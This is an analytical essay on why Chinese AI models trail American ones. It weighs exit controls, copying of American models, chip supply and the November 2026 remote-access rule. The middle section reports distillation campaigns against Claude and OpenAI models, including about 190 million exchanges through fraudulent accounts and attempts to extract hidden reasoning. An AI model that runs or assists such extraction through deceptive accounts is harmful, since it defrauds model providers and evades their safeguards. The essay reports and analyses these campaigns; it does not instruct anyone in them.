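China's government long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, and it has now extended these restrictions to private AI and chip companies. According to 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, which relays a Bloomberg report, leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to go abroad, and since September 2026 so do the spouses and children of some executives. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, describes new exit rules from the same month that also let officials stop engineers and founders from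 leaving. The restrictions keep experienced people in Chinese labs, but researchers in California might be less willing to follow Yang Zhilin's example and return to China if they don't know whether they could leave again.

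## How much do data and copying from American models explain?

Data is the one input that Chinese labs can get directly from their American competitors, by querying their models and training on the answers. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official says Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people close to Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several factors. If the official is right, the lag of four to eight months depends on access that American companies are now trying to cut off.

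### What labs train on

Most pretraining data is public text. Chinese labs can collect websites, books and code about as easily as American ones, so access to public text explains little of the lag.

Expert annotation is scarcer. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. Liang told investors that DeepSeek lacked this kind of data. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes labs buying datasets after the first customer's exclusive rights have run out. A lab that does this will be months behind even if its research is just as good, and none of the American measures restricts the purchase.

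Training environments are tasks with an automatic check, such as fixing a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. Developers use them to train models by reinforcement learning. The hard part is building enough varied environments and making sure that the model can't pass the checks without doing the task.

The outputs of stronger models can partly replace each of the other three kinds of data, serving as text, worked solutions, or tasks and checks.

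### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced the original method in 2015. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the text:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, KL measures how far apart they are, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the text badly, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the KL term and that penalty.

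A Chinese lab can't do this with Claude or GPT, because American companies sell the text of an answer and not the full probabilities behind it. Instead, it sends the model a prompt $x$, saves the answer $y$, and trains its own model to predict that answer token by token:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is ordinary training, except that a machine wrote the text. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning behind them, which American companies now mostly hide.

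A worked solution from Claude can replace one from a paid expert, and it can also save compute. Without such examples, a lab can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the successful attempts, but the failed ones use chip time. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that worked solutions from another model appeal to labs short of compute because a lab can reuse the result of one expensive query.

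Blocking distillation therefore strains different inputs at different labs. A rich company can hire experts instead, which takes money and time. A lab with spare chips can generate its own examples. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback that hurts independent labs most and large technology companies less. Attributing the resulting delay to data correctly identifies what was blocked, but the input a lab lacked might have been capital or compute.

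### What American companies have counted

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
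|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, but the periods differ, so it is a poor guide to which lab copies most. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, and its count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the number Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

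Only some of these exchanges became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers its answers, saving at least some for training. But the count leaves out campaigns that Anthropic missed, transcripts that labs bought from resellers, and everything taken from other companies' models. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the labs "with high confidence", but others can't check this against the logs, which only Anthropic has.

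OpenAI's accusation has less evidence behind it. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

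In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns and don't measure what the companies gained. They also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but those two American models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but the dates still don't fit.

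China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. American companies do use distillation, routinely training small models on the answers of their own large ones, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts.

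### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late for training on its outputs to have mattered for Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and for part of that time American export controls kept customers from using Fable at all. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic found only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. The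 distillation campaign that OpenAI detected began about two weeks before Kimi K3's release, so it can't have contributed much either.

Older Claude models are a more plausible source. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, mostly to Opus. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million exchanges from Moonshot by February, which left Moonshot plenty of time to use them in Kimi K3. Moonshot could still be right that they made little difference, because the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

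### What does copying add to capability?

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the gain directly, though on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B. It trained the model either on questions with bare answers or on answers with reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, bare answers raised the score from 0.8% to 3.4%, and reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a set of harder contest problems, the model scored 11% with bare answers and only 12% to 16% with reasoning. The starting score on GSM8K is so low that the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form, so part of the large gain there may come from learning the form.

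Claude now summarises its reasoning to make copied transcripts less useful. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learned a fair amount from summaries, though less than from full reasoning.

For larger models, the best independent estimate is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One of its examples is DeepSeek's own experiment, in which DeepSeek-R1 taught several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH test contest mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science:

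| Model | Parameters used at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Middle-sized student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI, distillation of this kind reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the savings vary so much between benchmarks, relying on just one could be misleading. Across a broader set of benchmarks, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not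 tenfold.

If "several times" means three, the rule for converting training compute into months gives

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 3}{\ln G} \approx 4 \text{ to } 5 \text{ months}$$

where $G$, the yearly growth in American effective compute, is between 12-fold and 25-fold. That is a lot next to a lag of four to eight months. However, the saving is a guess drawn from a few benchmarks, and American labs get part of it as well when they distil their own models.

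Some of the gain from distillation may also be illusory. According to a White House memo of April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". This is hard to reconcile with the official view that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Both can be true only if much of the narrowing is limited to benchmarks. In that case, blocking distillation would lengthen the measured lag more than the real one. Lebovic disputes the memo and gives the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

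Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, is more cautious. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said the public evidence leaves the size of the benefit unclear, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

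### The case that distillation matters less

The sceptics' main argument is that copied answers help at the start of training, when they show a model what good reasoning looks like, but the larger gains come later, from reinforcement learning. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert concludes that distillation has become less important as labs have spent more on reinforcement learning. He thinks its main use now is in new fields where a lab has no examples of its own.

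Labs can also train a model without starting from copied data. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, straight from a pretrained model. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that American labs do the same thing as Chinese ones, but distil from humans, and that China has plenty of experts it could pay if it had to. On this view, Chinese labs copy from models because it is cheaper and easier.

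The strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model wrote its own attempts and a teacher model scored every token. Replacing the student's usual teacher with either of two models that did well on a hard programming benchmark lowered the student's score. The researchers then trained the student on 1,110 demonstrations from one of those two models. In one run of distillation after that, its best-of-five score still fell by 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.5) within five updates. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers weaker than the student could help during pretraining, although stronger ones generally helped more. Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, so they work only with open models or a lab's own. These results suggest that a Chinese lab cut off from Claude would have other teachers.

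The scale of the campaigns is the best evidence that copying helps, since Alibaba would probably not have run thousands of fake accounts for something useless. But even a modest benefit could justify the expense, because Uren reports that Chinese users of the grey market pay 70% to 90% less than official prices. The scale is also hard to explain. Lambert puts a typical set of examples for the early stage at around a million prompts, while Alibaba's exchanges came to 151 million. Each step of a long programming task may count as an exchange, or labs may use the answers in more ways than he assumes.

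There is evidence for the second possibility. Lambert thinks the hard part is making prompts and environments, which a lab has to build for itself. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, that Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it judge answers. American models may therefore be helping with the work that sceptics consider the bottleneck. Narrow estimates of distillation leave out this help, because a student model can benefit from an environment Claude wrote without being trained on Claude's own answers.

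The sceptics have interests too. Zyphra trains on other models' answers, and so did the team behind Olmo 3.

Lambert's newsletter describes distillation as a "shortcut to more compute" (Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). The chips that write the answers are a small part of this. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would make 190 million exchanges at most 4.8 trillion tokens. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token. Even if the teacher used 800 billion parameters at a time, the size Liang gave for the world's largest model, writing them all would take

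$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{11}) \times (4.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is less than a tenth of a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. A Chinese lab mainly saves the compute and research that made the teacher model good enough to answer.

### Where would a lead of 12 to 24 months come from?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the US stops chip smuggling, closes access to foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking tools and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

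The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but the earlier estimates allow a rough check. The starting lag is four to eight months. Losing a threefold saving from distillation would add four to five months. Losing all foreign compute would raise the national compute ratio from about 8:1 to 12:1, adding up to two more months if training runs shrink in proportion. The total is roughly 10 to 15 months, which reaches the lower part of Anthropic's range. This assumes that Chinese labs lose all access to both distillation and foreign compute and find no replacement, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

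The upper part of the range depends on a lead in compute widening over time by speeding up research, as Anthropic argues it does. That could happen, but the lag has stayed fairly steady so far, and nobody knows how much copying has helped keep it steady.

Anthropic sells the models that Chinese labs are copying and competes with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would profit from everything it recommends here. Several leaders of Chinese labs have also said that their labs are short of compute, but Anthropic's claims about distillation rest largely on its own logs and unpublished research.

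### When both routes close at once

Suppose, using invented numbers, that chip controls would put Chinese labs 12 months behind if they copied nothing from American models, and that copying cuts the lag to six months. Analysts would measure a six-month lag, and some would conclude that the chip controls had done little. If American companies then blocked the copying, the lag would grow to 12 months, and anyone looking only at the chip controls would think they had started to work, although nothing about chips had changed.

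It would be equally wrong to credit distillation barriers with all of the extra six months. As in the earlier example with two levers, part of the delay may exist only because both the barriers and chip controls are in force. Anthropic adds that tighter chip controls would also make copying harder, because distilling effectively takes a minimum amount of compute.

This confusion now matters in practice because the push against distillation and the remote access rule came within a few months of each other. If the lag is longer in 2027, either could be responsible. Either could also explain a single delay, such as that of Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

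Comparing labs could help separate the effects of the remote access rule from those of the distillation barriers. ByteDance rents a great deal of compute abroad, but neither Anthropic nor the security agencies list it as a distiller, which fits its managers' claim that they don't distil. If the remote access rule is what slows Chinese labs, ByteDance should fall behind more than labs that relied on copying and rented little compute. It should gain on those labs if the distillation barriers are the cause. Comparing progress across skills would also help, because Lambert's account implies that a lab cut off from American models should struggle first in fields that are new to it.

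Neither comparison will work unless the barriers to copying are effective. Uren doubts that Washington can shut down the grey market, because its customers include students, professors and programmers as well as labs, and resellers save customers' conversations and sell them on. If copying continues through such channels, an unchanged lag in 2027 won't show that distillation never mattered.

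## What do release dates and delays show?

An analyst can try to explain a late model by estimating when the lab should have released it, then looking for something that changed between that date and the actual release, such as a new rule. If the lab lost access to chips in that time, the analyst may suspect that this caused the delay, based only on the timing.

A delay is measured against an expected date, which comes either from the lab's plan or from the time between its earlier releases. Labs rarely publish plans, so most planned dates reach the public through anonymous sources, and journalists probably hear of a plan more often when it has gone wrong. Labs can also hold back a finished model until a rival has shown its own, or rush one out before a holiday. Big training projects also run late at labs that aren't subject to chip controls. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5,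 and Meta postponed the largest of its Llama 4 models in 2025.

Small updates make it hard to say what the normal interval is. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually takes six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Here are its main language models since the summer of 2025:

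| Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 |

Moonshot releases something about every three months, but its last whole-number version, K3, came a year after K2. Its major releases are six months apart only if K2, K2.5 and K3 count as major and the others don't. By that count, Kimi K4 is due in January 2027. If only whole-number versions count, K4 wouldn't be late before July 2027.

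A better measure would be the date a lab first reaches a given score, whatever the model is called. But the analyst would then have to predict the score as well as the date, without any leaks of planned scores to work from.

### DeepSeek's late models

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A month later, Reuters reported that the company had planned to release a successor in early May and now hoped to do so sooner. The successor was widely called R2, but no model of that name appeared.

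In August 2025 sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek's new model had missed its May release date mainly because of technical problems with Huawei's chips. The newspaper reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1's success. DeepSeek tried to train the new model on them, but the problems continued even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. One source also said that labelling the data had taken longer than expected, and Liang reportedly wanted more time to build a stronger model. The Information, an American technology news site, had reported in June that Liang was unhappy with the model's performance.

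These explanations point to different inputs. Labelling concerns data and the people who produce it, which fits what Liang later told investors about annotation. His dissatisfaction explains little, since a model can disappoint because of too few chips, poor data or a bad idea. The Huawei story concerns compute, but DeepSeek had Nvidia chips available and lost the time by trying to do without them. Beijing's encouragement was the direct cause, though Beijing might not have cared which chips DeepSeek used if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's.

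In April 2025, a month before R2 was due, the US started requiring licences for Nvidia's H20. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead by blaming that decision for R2's delay. The H20 is mainly useful for serving users, and a model due in May should have been well into training by April.

Other labs' releases are better evidence of what delayed DeepSeek. Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, although both companies faced the same American chip controls as DeepSeek. The cause was therefore probably particular to DeepSeek, such as its attempt to use Huawei's chips or Liang's high standards. The controls may still have slowed all three companies alike.

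DeepSeek's V4 was late too, but how late depends on which expected release date is used. The Information reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek would release V4 in mid-February, but it came out in late April, about two months later. DeepSeek had taken just under eight months to get from V2 to V3, which it released in December 2024. At that pace, V4 would have arrived in August 2025, eight months before it did. That August, DeepSeek instead released V3.1, which combined its ordinary and reasoning models in one, so R2 may have been merged into the main series rather than delayed.

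Before V4's release, press reports said DeepSeek had spent months adapting the model to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Running a finished model on a new chip is easier than training on it, so this adaptation work is not a second failure of the kind the Financial Times described. V4 Pro also has more than twice as many parameters as V3, so it would have taken longer on any hardware.

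If the Huawei account is right, much of the delay came from switching to a new chip, which requires a lab to adapt its software and habits. Switching should delay a lab less the next time. Several other Chinese labs may now have to make the same move.

### From Kimi K3 to the November rule

The strong performance of Kimi K3 in July 2026 seems to have prompted work on the remote access rule. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through a party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS enforcement officials began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The Information, cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

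Here, then, a good Chinese model led to a stricter rule, and not the other way round.

In August it was unclear whether BIS could regulate rentals at all, because Congress had given it power over goods and not over cloud services. The rule gets round this by requiring licences for the chips and not for the rentals. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force from 19 November, officials wrote openly that they wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. (The text calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, as a presidential order now requires.)

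Several details affect what the rule can do to release dates:

- The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips.
- Officials will review applications case by case, so a Chinese lab may keep some of its compute.
- Chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, don't need this licence. ByteDance could presumably go on renting chips abroad to run TikTok's recommendations.
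- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the tenants are, unless the company receiving them is American and the exporter reports the shipment.

A cluster at the threshold of roughly 760 H100s is far too small to train a leading model. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would need about ten years for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. A lab can't avoid the threshold by networking many small sites to work as one, because the rule counts them together, according to Morrison Foerster. A lab could still spread separate experiments over several unconnected sites.

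Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", which could limit their supply of new chips but wouldn't require them to switch off the old ones. The rule alone therefore didn't force any operator to drop a Chinese customer in 2026. If it delayed a model that year, it was because companies acted before the deadline.

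According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they couldn't ship servers already on order. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

Other things changed in the same weeks, so an event study of November 2026 would have to separate the effects of at least four events. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some American licences. Beijing was still keeping out the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The barriers to distillation had been going up since the summer.

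### Which delays have already happened?

On 26 November Reuters reported what people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot had said about their next models. Tencent and Alibaba had spoken to investors the week before. The press tended to present all of this as one story of delay, but only one company had missed a date:

| Company | What had happened by late November | What people expected |
|---|---|---|
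| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 behind its November schedule, partly because of barriers to distillation | Release at the end of the year, or in early 2027 or later because of the rule |
| Moonshot | Barriers to distillation slowed its work, with no known missed date | A year or more between major models if it loses all compute abroad |
| Tencent | No delay reported | More time to train the next Hunyuan model |
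| Alibaba | No delay reported | Too early to say for its Qwen models |

Moonshot's forecast is the most dramatic, but the interval would double only if the company lost all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027, a year after K3. BIS can grant licences, and Rhodium Group considers a muddled policy between strict enforcement and deal-making the most likely outcome. Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Renting in Europe will be of limited help because the rule covers data centres everywhere outside the US, though a small or licensed site there would still be legal.

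The forecast also comes from an anonymous source, and Moonshot would benefit if its investors blamed Washington for a late model. But it is specific, and the company depends on rented chips, so the forecast deserves more weight than a general complaint.

What would a year between major models do to the lag? Because the lag grows by one day every day between releases, its average over an interval of $T$ months is

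$$\text{average lag} = \text{lag on release day} + \frac{T}{2}$$

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on its release day. Counting only Kimi K3, the average lag until a new model replaced it would be 7.4 months if that took six months and 10.4 months if it took a year. The longer wait would actually add less than three months to the average lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and models from other labs fill part of the gap between releases.

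A source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work. This slowdown is hard to see in the release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, three months after K3, which is Moonshot's normal pace. Perhaps the safeguards affected only K4, or perhaps K3.1 Pro would have been better without them. Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models, so part of the slowdown may already be over.

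### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would now take longer to train the next version of Hunyuan, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." But its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models (inference) and needs what he called a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips to do so. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports both remarks.

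This division matches what China's own chips can do. They can serve users reasonably well, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that training on them is much harder. The division also means that the rule could slow the development of Chinese models without affecting Chinese companies' revenue, at least for a while.

Tencent's release dates offer an imperfect test of Lau's forecast. According to 凤凰网, Tencent released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026. The latest, Hy4, came out around the middle of November, so at that pace the next is due in January 2027. But Tencent can hardly be training each "major version" from scratch at that pace, so it could hide a delay by releasing smaller improvements on schedule.

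Tencent's accounts suggest that it was rushing to secure compute before the rule arrived. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier, when it had complained that it couldn't get enough AI chips. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, according to 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan, apparently for compute. Since the rule, it has been getting out of some of its prepaid contracts.

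The spending could be a response to demand for its AI products, or an attempt to secure compute before Washington acted. Kok and colleagues mention a Reuters report of 12 November, four days before the announcement, that Chinese companies were scrambling for capacity abroad. If the aim was to get ahead of Washington, the rule affected spending before it took effect. But companies can't have foreseen everything, since the Commerce Department had shelved its own drafts by August and the final rule, according to BIS, was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

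Alibaba was less specific about its models but gave figures for its business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rule would affect the next year's products and services and that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%, before returning to 50% or more by 2028. AI and cloud revenue grew by 53% in the quarter he was reporting on. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to Caixin, and expects most of its new AI compute after 2027 to come from its own chip division, T-Head.

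Wu also said that T-Head's current chips can fully support training even "ultra-large-scale" models, though Alibaba has a good reason to praise the chips because it plans to list T-Head, its chip division, on the stock market. If the chips can do this at a reasonable cost, and Alibaba can get enough of them, the rule shouldn't delay Qwen much. But Wu expects production to increase only in 2027 or 2028, and he wouldn't say what happens to Qwen until then.

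Executives are accountable for what they say on an earnings call, but a forecast as vague as Lau's "longer" can't be proved wrong. A company that warns of a delay in November can also use that warning as an excuse in January.

### The order of events at Zhipu

GLM-5.5 is the most useful case because part of its delay came before the November rule. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, but by the time of the Reuters report it hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year. It was still training the model when it should have been testing it. A lab doesn't fall a month behind in the ten days between 16 and 26 November, so the delay must have begun before the rule existed.

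The rule could have affected Zhipu in advance. BIS had been reviewing compute rentals since August, and a worried provider might have refused to rent to Zhipu, though nobody has reported such a refusal. Zhipu also depends less on compute abroad than Moonshot does, because its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, is partly running.

The order of events makes the rule an unlikely cause of the first month of delay. That doesn't prove that barriers to distillation caused it, since the evidence for them comes from one anonymous person, who said they were partly responsible. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times the 750 billion of the model behind GLM-5.4, and an increase of that size is itself a reason for delay. If Zhipu used its new data centre for training, it may also have had the kind of trouble DeepSeek had with Huawei's chips.

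Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the barriers did cause the first month, and that the rule then pushes the release from the end of December to the end of March. The model would be about four months late. Going by the calendar, one would blame the barriers for one month and the rule for three. But if Zhipu had finished the model in November as planned, the rule would have come too late to delay it:

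| Levers in force | Delay of GLM-5.5 in months |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Barriers to distillation only | 1 |
| November rule only | 0 |
| Both | 4 |

The three extra months exist only because the barriers and the rule are both in force. The Shapley value splits those months equally between the two, so it attributes 2.5 months of the total delay to the barriers and 1.5 to the rule. A small delay can become a long one because it exposes a model to the next restriction, and this would happen to any lab running late for any reason.

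On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of two to three trillion parameters thanks to a new design. If that is true, the delay to its flagship, GLM-5.5, has set back Zhipu's capabilities much less than it would seem. But Zhipu has a strong incentive to make this claim while its flagship is late.

### Labs that rent and labs that own

If the rule is what slows Chinese AI, labs that rent abroad should fall behind labs that own chips in China. Here is how the main labs differ, with the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each in its September report:

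| Lab | Compute abroad | Chips in China | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents it to train its models | Little known | 23 million |
| ByteDance | Rents a great deal | Many | None reported |
| Zhipu | Enough for the rule to threaten GLM-5.5 | Own data centre, partly running | 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Trains in Southeast Asia | Many, including its own design | 151 million |
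| Tencent | Rents in Japan | Many | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Little known | Some Nvidia, waiting for more Chinese ones | 12.1 million |

Because Moonshot depends on both rented chips and American models, it is one of the worst labs for telling the levers apart, even though it is the obvious one to watch. ByteDance is more informative because it is exposed almost entirely to the rule. DeepSeek may be the reverse, copying a lot and renting little compute, but outsiders know too little about its compute to be sure.

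Comparing these labs doesn't isolate the effect of chip access. The large companies that own chips in China also rent them abroad, and Lau said that Tencent faces constraints on both rented and self-built compute (钛媒体, 2026, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*). Small and large labs also differ in money, staff and access to loans. If Moonshot falls behind Alibaba in 2027, the cause may be more cautious investors rather than a lack of chips.

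The most serious problem is that labs that lose their foreign compute will look for chips in China, leaving fewer for the labs they are supposed to be compared with. SMIC, which makes many of these chips, is already running at 98% of its capacity, according to Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues quote. New customers will therefore mostly get chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Ho says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, and he expects fierce competition for them.

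Take an invented example. Both kinds of lab used to release a major model every six months. The rule lengthens the interval to 12 months for the labs that rented, and the competition for Chinese chips lengthens it to eight months for the labs that didn't. The usual comparison gives

$$(12 - 6) - (8 - 6) = 4 \text{ months}$$

although the rule cost the first group six months and the second group two. The estimate is too low because it subtracts the harm to the second group instead of adding it. In the extreme case, the displaced labs would compete until everyone had lost the same share of their compute. About a third of the compute that Chinese users have is abroad, so every lab would be down by a third, and the comparison would find no effect at all.

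The gap between the two groups can also overstate the shortage's harm to Chinese AI as a whole. This happens if companies profit from the shortage by renting out chips at high prices, then spend that profit on research. Ho thinks Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their larger rivals, and Tencent has started selling compute to outside customers.

Rental prices would show which of these is happening. If displaced labs are competing for chips at home, prices inside China should rise while prices abroad fall. There is a first sign of the fall abroad. The Business Times reports that renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, 7% less. Data centres in Asia have also been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price drop could have many causes, and some of it may have come before the rule. If it continues, it will also make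 compute cheaper for American labs, and the lag could grow a little even if Chinese progress stayed the same.

### Which outcomes in 2027 would favour which explanation?

The rule comes too late for the first models of 2027 to show much about its effect. A model that Moonshot releases in January will have been trained mostly on chips that the company could still legally rent. If Kimi K4 appears on schedule and does well, that will be evidence against the barriers to distillation being a serious obstacle, but almost no evidence about the rule. The first test of the rule will be a model whose main training run starts after 17 February, and such a model is unlikely to come out before the middle of the year.

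GLM-5.5 has an earlier deadline. If Zhipu releases it by the end of December, the rule did not delay it. A release in March would fit the forecast, but it would also fit ordinary trouble with a very large model. The pattern across labs will be more informative than either date:

| Explanation | What should happen in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Loss of compute abroad | ByteDance and Moonshot slow down from the spring, and labs whose landlords get licences recover |
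| Barriers to distillation | Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek slip from the start of the year, while ByteDance keeps its pace |
| Shortage of Chinese chips | Nearly everyone slows down, including labs that never rented abroad, and prices inside China rise |
| Trouble switching to Chinese chips | Each lab has one long delay when it switches, then returns to its earlier pace |
| Ordinary trouble with larger models | Labs that attempt a big jump in size are late, in the US as well as in China |

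The explanations in the first and third rows overlap, because the rule makes the domestic shortage worse. To tell how much of the shortage the rule caused, we would need to know how long the queue for Huawei's chips was before November. DeepSeek's wait of more than a year is evidence that the queue was already long.

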